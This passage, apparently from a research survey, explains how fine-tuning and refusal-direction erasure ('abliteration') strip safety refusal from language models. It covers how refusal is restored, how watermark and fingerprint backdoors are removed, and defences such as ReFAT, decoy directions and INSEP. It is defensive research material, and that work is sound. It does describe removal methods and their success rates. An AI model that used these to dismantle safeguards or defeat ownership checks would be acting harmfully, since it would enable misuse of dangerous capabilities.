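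$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{safety}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pretraining}}}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{safety}}|}$$

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the looser one stretches more under the same force.

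One of the theory's two predictions, called resistance, is that it should be easier to train a model back towards its earlier state than further away from it. The researchers saved models at three points during fine-tuning and trained them on one another's outputs. Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes very small (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

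The other is rebound, which *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains as a pull back toward the pretrained state that gets stronger the further safety training has moved a model from it. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

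Using elasticity to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal has several problems. The rebound tests used unsafe data, so they don't show that harmless data has the same effect. The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the order matters. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues list this assumption as the theory's main limitation.

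Other experiments contradict the rebound prediction. In the tests of data similarity, models trained on more safety data remained less harmful after both harmless and harmful tuning. Guo and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, then tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models with more safety training gave fewer unsafe responses in all four comparisons. Where the gap was largest, 59.6% of responses were unsafe with more safety training and 85.7% with less.

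Backdoors raise a more basic objection to explaining the loss of refusal by dataset size. An attacker also plants a backdoor with very little data compared with pretraining, so if the amount of data were decisive, fine-tuning should remove backdoors as easily as it weakens refusal. Clean fine-tuning does remove some backdoors, but others survive it. A theory based on dataset size also has to account for triggers to explain this difference.

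The best-supported explanation is that refusal has a broad trigger and is a shallow behaviour that receives large updates early in fine-tuning. This explanation is incomplete. In tests by Guo and colleagues, adapters largely protected refusal at 100 examples but protected it much less in Llama at 5,000, so longer training also seems to weaken refusal through some slower process.

### Is lost refusal suppressed or deleted?

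Research on image classifiers suggests that whether refusal can be restored depends on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on clean images mostly suppressed backdoors, while exact purification, which trains on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger, came close to deleting them. By analogy, harmless fine-tuning should only suppress refusal, but training a model to answer harmful requests should delete it.

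Evidence supports the first half of this prediction. After tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe responses back to 0%. After tuning on 5,000, they needed 50. They also checked which words each layer of the tuned Llama model favoured. Refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but compliance words rose earlier and ended up stronger. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take speech as input, where harmless tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm intact.

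Two other results from Guo and colleagues are weaker evidence than they seem. Starting the fine-tuned model's responses with "I'm sorry" cut unsafe responses from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the safety training was still there. But Qi and colleagues got much the same effect in base models that had never had safety training. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. Some such result was almost certain, because the final layer's activations largely determine the next word.

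The second half of the prediction fails. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful examples, then on a single refusal repeated ten times. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response.

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

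One refusal example was still enough to restore refusal after fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. The choice of refusal mattered somewhat. Llama 2 7B still answered between 0% and 16.4% of harmful requests, depending on the topic of the refusal, and general refusals worked best.

Quick recovery doesn't prove that refusal was only suppressed unless refusal is slow to learn from scratch. Llama 2 7B allows a rough comparison. In the similarity study, the base model still gave harmful responses to about 22% of harmful requests after training on 1,000 safety examples, and to 3.3% after 7,774. The stripped chat model went from 95.2% to 0% after one safety example. This large difference suggests that much of the original training survived. But the base model was also learning from 52,000 ordinary conversations, which would have diluted the refusals, and the two studies used different judges.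 A fairer test would use the same single example to train a base model that had chat training but no safety training.

The repair may also not have returned the models to their original state. All three ended up refusing more than they did before the tampering, so the example may have added new caution as well as restoring the old. Their scores on mathematics, summaries and database queries barely changed, so they don't refuse everything, but they may still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

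Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the gradient from a refusal example. They split it into perpendicular directions with strengths σ and calculated how much of its energy lies in the strongest k:

$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 directions contained 92% of the gradient's energy. This isn't strong evidence that refusal is unusually simple, because each token in an example adds at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, and the example was only a couple of sentences long. Moving the weights along 20 of these directions was enough to restore refusal, which is a more useful finding.

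These results fit Jain and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper over a model's existing abilities. Refusal training could be one wrapper over the ability to give harmful answers, and tampering could be a second wrapper over the refusals. A single refusal example can also build on the tendency to refuse that models already have after pretraining. An image classifier has no such tendency to obey a planted trigger, which may be why exact purification lasted longer.

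The same repair also disabled a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and it answered 92.7% of the harmful requests that included the trigger. Training it on one refusal example without the trigger reduced this to 0%. However, they used only 100 triggered examples to create the backdoor, and, as with BEEAR, stronger refusals may have overridden it rather than removed it.

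### Who can use a cheap repair

Being able to restore refusal with little computation and few examples is useful to a company that tunes models for its customers, because it controls the weights and can repair them after every job. The repair by Zhang and colleagues took about a minute of computing time for Llama 2 7B. Repairing GPT-4.1 took ten examples, only because OpenAI's service doesn't accept fewer, and its rate of harmful responses fell from 12.4% back to 0% with almost no change in its other scores.

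A developer can also use the difference between the weights of a chat model and its base model as a record of what safety training changed. SafeLoRA, a 2024 method that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, projects the updates from fine-tuning onto that difference when the two diverge too much. It usually made models safer, but sometimes much less accurate. The safest version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned on mathematics gave harmful responses to 2.5% of unsafe prompts instead of 6.9%, but its accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. A less strict version gave harmful responses to 3.2% and kept nearly all the accuracy. The method made Qwen3 8B tuned on science questions less accurate and slightly more harmful.

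*HyperSafe* (2026) describes a way to restore refusal without changing the fine-tuned model's weights. A small separate network checks each prompt and routes harmful ones to a refusal, while the fine-tuned model answers the rest.

None of this helps against someone who has downloaded a model and wants to remove its refusals. That person decides how to train the copy and whether to run a separate safety network beside it. Even if they received a repaired copy, they could remove its refusals again. In a test by Qi and colleagues, six training steps on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%.

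A backdoor defence that only suppresses the backdoor has a serious weakness, because the attacker may later revive the backdoor. When an attacker strips the refusals from a model, only that attacker can revive them, so the attacker has no reason to care whether they were deleted or suppressed.

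## What happened to backdoors that owners wanted to keep?

A company that sells or publishes a model may add a backdoor so that it can later prove a suspicious copy came from that model. It trains the model to give an odd response to a secret trigger, then checks whether the copy does the same. Researchers call such a backdoor a watermark or a fingerprint. As with refusal training, the owner wants the trained behavior to last and an attacker wants to remove it. Here the attacker is a thief, who succeeds if the copy fails the owner's check but still works well.

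### A secret set of images

To watermark image classifiers, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, trained them on ordinary photographs and 100 abstract images, each with a random label such as "automobile". On CIFAR-10, the watermarked network gave all 100 abstract images their assigned labels, while a network without the watermark did so for only 7%. Both networks classified about 93% to 94% of ordinary photographs correctly.

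The researchers also defined "hard to remove". A watermark qualifies if any method that removes it and keeps the network accurate would work equally well, in the same time, from an arbitrary starting network. The stolen weights then give the thief no advantage. The definition does not cover a thief who knows the trigger images.

To test whether watermarks last, researchers fine-tuned the marked networks with as much data and as many passes as the original training. Watermarks that were part of training from the start mostly survived. Those added to a finished network were weaker, and many disappeared when the researchers replaced the output layer and retrained the whole network. When a second party added its own watermark to a marked network, further tuning mostly erased the newer one and left the original. Refusal resembles the weaker kind of watermark, since it is usually trained in after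 pretraining.

An owner who shows the trigger images to prove ownership also gives the thief what they need to train the watermark away. Adi and colleagues propose publishing encrypted commitments to the images and labels in advance. The owner can then reveal a few at a time, or use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a judge without revealing any.

### Entangled watermarks

A thief can also lose a watermark without trying. In model extraction, the thief sends ordinary inputs to a model and trains a new network on its answers. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network whose two inputs normally lie between 0 and 1:

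$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2+2) + 1\big), \qquad R(z) = \max(0, z)$$

The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and anything above one half counts as a "yes". On ordinary inputs the expression simplifies to σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the answer is "yes" when the inputs add up to more than 1. The watermark is x₂ = −1, where the expression becomes σ(x₁) and the answer is "yes" for any positive x₁. A thief who sends only ordinary inputs sees only the simplified function. Jia and colleagues trained a copy using only ordinary inputs, and it answers "no" at x₂ = −1.

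In larger networks, too, they found that watermarked inputs activated different and fewer neurons than ordinary ones. Their remedy is to make the network represent both kinds of input in the same way. They measure the mixing with the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N activation vectors h, each belonging to a group g (watermarked inputs, or ordinary inputs with the watermark's target label), it is:

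$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; g_j = g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

The temperature T sets how much distant points count. If each vector's close neighbours all belong to its own group, the fraction is near 1 and S is near 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the fraction is about one half and S is about 0.69. The owner wants mixing, so training on watermarked batches subtracts S, summed over the layers l, from the ordinary classification loss:

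$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \kappa \sum_l S_l$$

A larger κ produces more entanglement but can reduce accuracy. The table shows how much more often the watermark worked after extraction than in unmarked networks, and how much accuracy the owner's network lost because of entanglement.

| Task | Ordinary watermark | Entangled watermark | Accuracy cost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3% | 65.7% | 0.1 |
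| Clothing | 9.0% | 58.1% | 0.2 |
| Clothing, deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% | 3.3 |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% | 0.3 |

Entanglement also made it hard to prune the watermark without losing accuracy. To get the watermark's success rate below 20%, a thief had to prune so many neurons that accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points. Pruning followed by fine-tuning did less damage, but the watermark still worked about 20% of the time until the thief had pruned around 40% of the neurons. The watermarked model labeled the fine-tuning data in this test, which helped preserve the watermark, whereas an attacker trying to remove refusal training can fine-tune on answers from other sources.

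These success rates are also much more useful for proving ownership than they would be for refusal. A watermark that works 19% of the time can establish ownership with 95% confidence in under 100 queries, but refusing 19% of harmful requests would hardly safeguard a model.

Jia and colleagues also tested how much the watermark depends on keeping its settings secret. They gave a thief the method and the trigger, but not the two classes that the watermark connects. The thief guessed a pair and trained the copy to separate watermarked from ordinary inputs. On clothing images, a wrong guess cut the watermark's success rate from 48.8% to 22.8%, and a correct guess cut it to 6.3%. On handwritten digits, the rate fell from 41.6% to 30.1% after a wrong guess and to 0.08% after a correct one. The researchers acknowledge that a thief who knows all the settings can defeat the scheme, and they compare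 the settings to cryptographic keys.

### A guarantee measured in distance

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, tried to replace such tests with a proof. They train the watermark while adding random noise to the weights. To check for it, the owner makes many noisy copies of the suspect network and takes the median of their accuracies on the trigger images. For any change δ to the weights θ that is smaller than ε:

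$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \;\ge\; h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta) \qquad \text{for all } \lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

The subscript on h gives the percentile of trigger accuracy among the noisy copies, σ is now the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight. If σ and ε are both 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the median trigger accuracy after tampering is at least the 16th percentile before it.

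In the best CIFAR-10 result at that distance, the guaranteed floor was 51%. At a distance of 1.2, it was only 5%. One pass of fine-tuning moved the weights by about 2.9 at a low learning rate and by about 20 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker would move the weights outside the guaranteed region after 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass. The watermark also lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

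A larger guarantee of this kind may not be possible, because it would have to cover every change of a given size, including destructive ones. Bansal and colleagues found that a deliberately destructive change of size 1.8 reduced a network's accuracy to 8.4%, worse than guessing among ten labels. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further but leaves the network working, because it moves them in harmless directions.

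The watermark often lasted longer than guaranteed when the owner checked it using copies of the network with added noise. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the median accuracy on the trigger images across these copies was still 100%. Without the noise, the network gave those images their assigned label only 9% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. An owner who can inspect the weights can still use the noisy check. For refusal, only testing the model without noise matters, because that is the model users interact with.

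### Eleven schemes tested together

Watermark designers usually tested their own schemes against a few attacks. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger set of attacks on eleven schemes, including those of Adi and Jia. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had chosen but not the secret key, and could reduce the model's accuracy by at most five percentage points.

None of the schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, attackers could remove any of the watermarks while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. The entangled watermark was also the only one on ImageNet to survive every attack that modified the stolen network's weights. It failed when the attacker trained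 a network, already pretrained on other images, on the stolen network's outputs.

That attack cost about $10 in computing time on ImageNet, compared with $43 for training a network from scratch, but it needed at least 500,000 unlabelled images. A variant removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets.

The accuracy lost by removing an entangled watermark depended greatly on the method. Simple pruning lowered accuracy by over 40 points in Jia's tests, but the best attack found by Lukas and colleagues lowered it by three or fewer. There was a similar gap between removing neurons and erasing a direction when the target was refusal.

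### Fingerprints in language models

A language-model fingerprint is usually a secret query paired with an unlikely reply. The owner sends the query to a service that may be running a stolen model and looks for the reply. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) defines fingerprint removal as something an attacker does without knowing the fingerprint in advance.

Ordinary use of a model rarely removes these fingerprints. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints still worked after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Most also survived fine-tuning on two unrelated datasets almost perfectly. Further fine-tuning removed none of the fingerprints in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026).

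Deliberate attacks are much more effective against fingerprints. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* and measured the share of secret queries that no longer identified the model. That share was 100% for eight schemes, 94% for one and 65% for the last, with little loss of usefulness. They point out that designers of backdoor fingerprints had implicitly relied on the query and reply staying secret. But a model tends to produce a memorised reply with unusual confidence, so whoever runs the model can detect and block such replies without knowing the query. The 2026 attacks also suppress fingerprints while the model is running, and succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against three schemes.

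These attacks leave the backdoor in the weights, but that is enough for a thief if the model's owner can only send queries. *MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the weights instead, using one short round of training to disrupt the model's learned associations and another to repair its ordinary performance. With fewer than 1,000 examples and no knowledge of the triggers, this method reduced the success rate of three kinds of fingerprint from 100% to 0% in three models of about 7 billion parameters.

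The repair was incomplete for one kind of fingerprint. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text, rose from 4.8 to 17.3 after the first round and fell to 7.3 after the second. For the other two kinds, perplexity ended lower than it had been with the fingerprint in place.

A secret trigger therefore protected these fingerprints well against people who were not trying to remove them, and poorly against people who were.

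### Tying refusal to a secret prompt

A company that controls how people use a model can tie the model's refusals to a secret trigger. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data. The attacker is a customer who uploads harmful examples, and an attack succeeds when the tuned model answers a harmful question without a stock refusal phrase.

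The provider adds a few safety examples, each pairing a harmful question with a refusal, to the customer's data. It puts a secret prompt p of 150 random tokens in front of the usual instructions s in these examples only. For questions u and answers a, the training objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{\text{customer}} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid s_i,\, u_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{safety}} \log P_\theta(a_i \mid p + s_i,\, u_i)$$

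The model learns to refuse harmful questions when p is present. The customer's harmful examples even help it learn this, because they show what to do when p is absent. Once the model is in use, the provider silently adds p to every conversation.

Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful examples and only 11 safety examples:

| Training | Llama 2 7B Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.3% | 5.5% |
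| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| With 11 ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| With 11 safety examples and the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

Compared with harmful tuning alone, adding the secret prompt did not make the models noticeably worse at general tasks. The prompt also helped when the customer mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Attacks on Llama then succeeded 72.0% of the time with no defence, 22.6% with ordinary safety examples and 10.6% with the secret prompt.

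The protection came mostly from the trained link between the prompt and refusal. Giving the same random tokens to a model trained on ordinary safety examples lowered attack success only from 34.9% to 33.1%. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly because a customer who guessed the prompt could train the model to ignore it.

The method works only if the provider controls both the training and every conversation. Someone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out. In tests on Llama, leaving it out raised attack success from 3.6% to 26.2%. That figure understates the risk for a downloaded model, because the provider had added safety examples to the harmful data, and an attacker working alone would leave them out. Publishing the prompt with the weights would not help, since attackers could then train against it.

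As the previous section described, ordinary refusal examples easily repaired models after harmful tuning, so a provider might not need a secret trigger. Being able to train the model last may be at least as valuable.

### What refusal can borrow from watermarks

Refusal in a downloaded model can't depend on a secret trigger, because the model has to refuse any harmful request a user might make. An attacker can therefore train directly on the trigger, which Adi and Jia assumed a thief could not do. Determined attackers removed watermarks even when the triggers were hidden, so merely training refusal in more firmly probably wouldn't make it last.

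Entanglement is more promising because, in principle, it doesn't depend on a secret. If refusal relied on the same features as the abilities an attacker wants, removing it would damage those abilities. But developers could not simply copy Jia's loss, which mixes watermarked inputs with ordinary inputs that should receive the same label. Harmful and harmless requests need opposite responses, so making a model represent them alike would probably make it refuse more harmless requests. This is already a problem for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Developers would have to entangle the refusal mechanism with useful abilities while keeping harmful and harmless requests distinct.

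It is also unclear how well entanglement works against an attacker who knows the trigger. Jia and colleagues showed that a thief with the right information could nearly eliminate the watermark, but the 40-point accuracy loss they reported comes from pruning without that information. For refusal, the relevant figure would be how much ability a model loses when an attacker trains it directly on harmful requests.

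## Which training designs make refusal harder to remove?

Refusal in a downloaded model can't depend on a secret, so developers have tried to change how the model refuses. Most of their defences address one weakness of ordinary refusal training, such as its reliance on a single direction. In this section, the attacker has the model's weights, and an attack succeeds when the model gives a harmful answer. Researchers often call permanently removing the refusal direction from the weights "abliteration", a word that appears in the names of some defences.

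### Spreading refusal out

Erasing one direction in a model's activations can disable refusal because harmful requests on very different subjects shift those activations in much the same way. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) attributes this partly to the repetitive openings of refusals in the training data.

The argument starts with the first token of a refusal. For harmful request i, let p be the probabilities the model gives to every possible first token, and let e be a list of zeros with a 1 at r, the token that the training example uses. W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, with one column w for each token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activations is:

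$$g_i = W\,(p_i - e_{r_i}) = W p_i - w_{r_i}$$

Every refusal that begins with "I" contributes the same term, the negative of the column for "I". If nearly all refusals begin that way and Wp doesn't outweigh this shared term, training pushes the activations for nearly all harmful requests in a similar direction.

Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors occupies. Stack the N target vectors e as the rows of a matrix E. Each row contains a single 1, so the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all the squared entries, is N. The columns for different tokens never overlap, so the squared spectral norm is simply the number of 1s in the fullest column. If c is the number of refusals that begin with token k, and f is their share of the total, then:

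$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{\lVert E\rVert_F^2}{\lVert E\rVert_2^2} = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

If 80% of the refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1/0.8 = 1.25, no matter how varied the other 20% are. With 16 equally common first tokens, it is 16.

This calculation covers only the training targets. The model's predictions and the matrix W can change the rank before it reaches the activations, so Labunets tested the effect in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. One test kept the weights fixed and varied the refusals paired with 80 harmful requests. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose as the number of openings grew from 1 to 16, but soon levelled off in the last layer. It was about twice as high in layer 7, one of the layers where erasing the refusal direction worked best.

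Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying only the number of openings between copies, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. The copies trained with more openings spread their refusals over more directions and lost fewer refusals when Labunets erased a single direction.

Varied openings look like an easy improvement, and they might also reduce over-refusal, much of which Kim and Kim traced to the stock apology. But the evidence comes from one small model and very little training data. Labunets also does not study the removal of several directions. Other researchers have found that erasing four directions stops more refusals than erasing one, so a higher stable rank may only mean that the attacker has to erase a few more directions.

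Extended-refusal training (2025) also spreads refusal out, by making it longer so that it covers many token positions and depends less on the opening. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that the method's evaluation used only the standard attack, which estimates one direction from average activations.

The training method matters as well as the wording. Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that most affected refusal. In the Llama model trained to imitate refusals, a single attention head had the largest effect. When the training answers included reasoning, one feed-forward block had the largest effect. Preference training, which uses preferred and rejected answers, spread the effect over several blocks. It also gave the best protection against harmful prompts. On a mixture of plain and disguised harmful requests, the Llama model gave unsafe answers to 1.2%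 after preference training, 6.7% after reasoning training and 34.3% after imitation training.

However, the preference-trained models refused about a third of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method produced refusal that was spread out, separable from general ability and correctable through small edits. In an open-weight model, being correctable through small edits is also a risk, because an attacker can make them too. The study mostly tested whether edits could strengthen refusal, so it doesn't show that spread-out refusal is harder to remove.

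### Training against simulated removal

Ordinary refusal training only shows the model its own intact activations, so the model can learn to rely on a direction that an attacker can erase. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, erase that direction during training. Their method, ReFAT, minimises:

$$-\,p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x,\, H - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x,\, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\text{help} \mid x_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

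Yu and colleagues train the model on harmful requests while erasing the refusal direction from its activations with probability p, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. Because training keeps changing the direction, they recalculate it every four steps.

"Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training" compared ReFAT with refusal training on the same data without erasing the refusal direction during training. The table shows the attack success rate when that direction was erased from the finished model.

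| Model | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In Llama and Mistral, most of the gain came from the simulated removal, while in Gemma more than half came from the additional refusal data. ReFAT changed MMLU scores by less than one point. Compliance with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell by four points in Mistral and hardly changed in the other two models.

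DeepRefusal is another 2025 method that erases refusal directions during fine-tuning, which forces the model to rebuild its refusals (Russinovich 2026, *Fool's Gold*).

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). At each training step, ART erases the refusal direction from one layer at a time and picks the edited model most likely to give harmful answers. It computes the change that makes those answers less likely in the edited model, then applies that change to the original weights. After ART, erasing the direction still produced harmful answers to 49% of prompts in Gemma 3 1B, down from 93%, and to 65% in Llama 3.1 8B, down from 99%. ART didn't protect Llama against fine-tuning on harmful examples. It also made Gemma refuse 11% of ordinary instructions, up from none.

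Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning instead. In simplified form, its objective is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{safe}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here, attack(θ) is the model's weights after several steps of harmful fine-tuning. The first term is small if the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to answer harmfully, and the second preserves ordinary behaviour. I-BAU, the backdoor defence for image classifiers, has the same structure. A second version of TAR is designed to remove hazardous knowledge and keep it from returning.

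### Decoys and aliases

An attacker who wants to erase the refusal direction must first find it, usually by comparing the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) try to corrupt that comparison.

They choose neurons that contribute little to the model and rewire them to respond to the refusal signal. If a is the strength of that signal, each neuron adds a decoy to the activations:

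$$\delta = s\,\beta\,a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

The direction u is perpendicular to the refusal direction, s and β set the strength, and σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. The decoy grows roughly as the square of a when the signal is strongly positive and nearly vanishes when it is strongly negative. Harmful requests therefore produce large decoys, and the difference between the averages points mostly along u.

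How far the attacker's estimate d points towards refusal depends on how much of it the refusal signal makes up:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert \Pi_{\text{refusal}}\, d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Π keeps only the part of d that lies along refusal. If the decoy is ten times as strong as the refusal signal, the overlap is 1/√101, or about 0.1. A small overlap doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing, so the researchers also train the decoys against a simulated attack.

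In Llama 3 8B, this defence reduced average attack success from 85.1% to 1.8% when the attacker estimated the direction once. In five other model families, the attack success rate was at most 8%. One optimisation run took about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with hours for the trained defences. Llama's MMLU score fell by 1.3 points, and its compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 94.8% to 91.6%.

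The protection was much weaker when the attacker kept re-estimating the direction. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time against a version with several kinds of decoy and 58% of the time against the best trained defence in the comparison. Adding decoy directions involves a trade-off, because a fixed decoy strength B, split equally among k directions, gives each only B/√k. With four groups of decoys instead of one, attacks that erased one direction succeeded more often (27% instead of 10%), while attacks that erased 16 succeeded less often (2% instead of 5%).

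Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, disguises the refusal signal itself. The method, AMRA, changes the matrices W that write to the model's activations:

$$\tilde W = W + (A - R)^\top R\, W$$

The rows of R are the main refusal directions, and the rows of A are random aliases. The product RW picks out the refusal signal. The edit subtracts this signal from its usual directions and writes it along the aliases instead. Truong then adjusts the matrices that read the activations so that later layers still process the aliases as refusal.

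Truong measured the result with a score that is higher when the model favours refusing. After the estimated direction was removed, Llama 3 8B scored 7.8 with the defence and 5.7 without it. Gemma 2 9B scored −1.3 with the defence and −16.0 without it, so the attack still partly worked on the protected model. The defence also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6% and its MMLU score from 74.1% to 69.3%. Llama lost 1.4 and 0.35 points on the same tests.

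Aliases are useless if the developer has already released the ordinary model, because an attacker can work on that copy. The decoy tests likewise assume that the attacker has never had the original weights.

### Merging harmful and harmless activations

Copying entangled watermarks directly would probably increase over-refusal, as the previous section explained. Brugere and colleagues' defence, INSEP, therefore mixes harmful and harmless requests only along the direction that the attacker estimates, and adds other training terms so that the model still answers the two differently.

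For each request, let p be the position of its activations along the estimated refusal direction. INSEP reduces the separation between harmful and harmless requests:

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p]\big)^2}{\text{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[p] + \text{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[p]}$$

Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering d just by shrinking its activations. Suppose the averages are 4 units apart and both variances are 1. Then d is 8. Halving every activation leaves d at 8, but moving the averages to 1 unit apart lowers it to 0.5. At each step, the method trains on the requests that remain easiest to separate. Other terms train the model to keep its original refusals and helpful answers, and to refuse even when a harmful reply has already begun.

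In Qwen2.5 7B, erasing the estimated direction raised the average harm score to 0.80 out of 1 in the original model but only 0.05 after INSEP. An automated search for the best weight edit raised the score to 0.85 in the original model and 0.17 after INSEP. INSEP left the MMLU score unchanged and raised over-refusal by about one percentage point. Brugere and colleagues tested eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. On a combined measure of harm, answer quality and retained knowledge, INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models.

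Those results come from the designers' own benchmark, where the attacker's prompts largely overlapped INSEP's training prompts, although the protection also held with a separate set of prompts. The designers didn't test attackers who optimise a new direction on the protected model. They also didn't test harmful fine-tuning, the most effective kind of attack in TamperBench.

### False answers after tampering

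The defences so far try to preserve refusal. Russinovich instead assumes the attacker will remove it and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. The method trains the model to refuse as usual while intact, but to give fluent answers with a critical error once someone has erased its refusal direction.

This is a backdoor that protects the developer. Its trigger is the model's tampered state rather than a phrase in the prompt, and its payload is a false answer. To check that a model can learn such a trigger, Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a harmless marker. When the training simulated the removal of refusal, the marker appeared in 0.55% of responses from the intact model and 99.98% after a real attack. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78.31% of responses from the intact model and 0.14% after the attack.

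In the main experiment, seven of eight models met the targets Russinovich had set in advance. After the attack, a separate judge found fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers to hazardous requests. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in unprotected models, which also make mistakes. Nothing in the answers shows which ones are wrong, so an attacker would have to check every critical detail.

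Even with this protection, a determined effort to extract the truth from Qwen3 14B recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of prompts, and the rate was considerably higher for some other models. The defence depends on the attacker having no independent source of correct information, and, like aliases, it fails if an unprotected copy is public. A false answer about a dangerous procedure may also be dangerous itself, and Russinovich says safe deployment would require much closer supervision of the false content.

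### Making harmful tuning self-defeating

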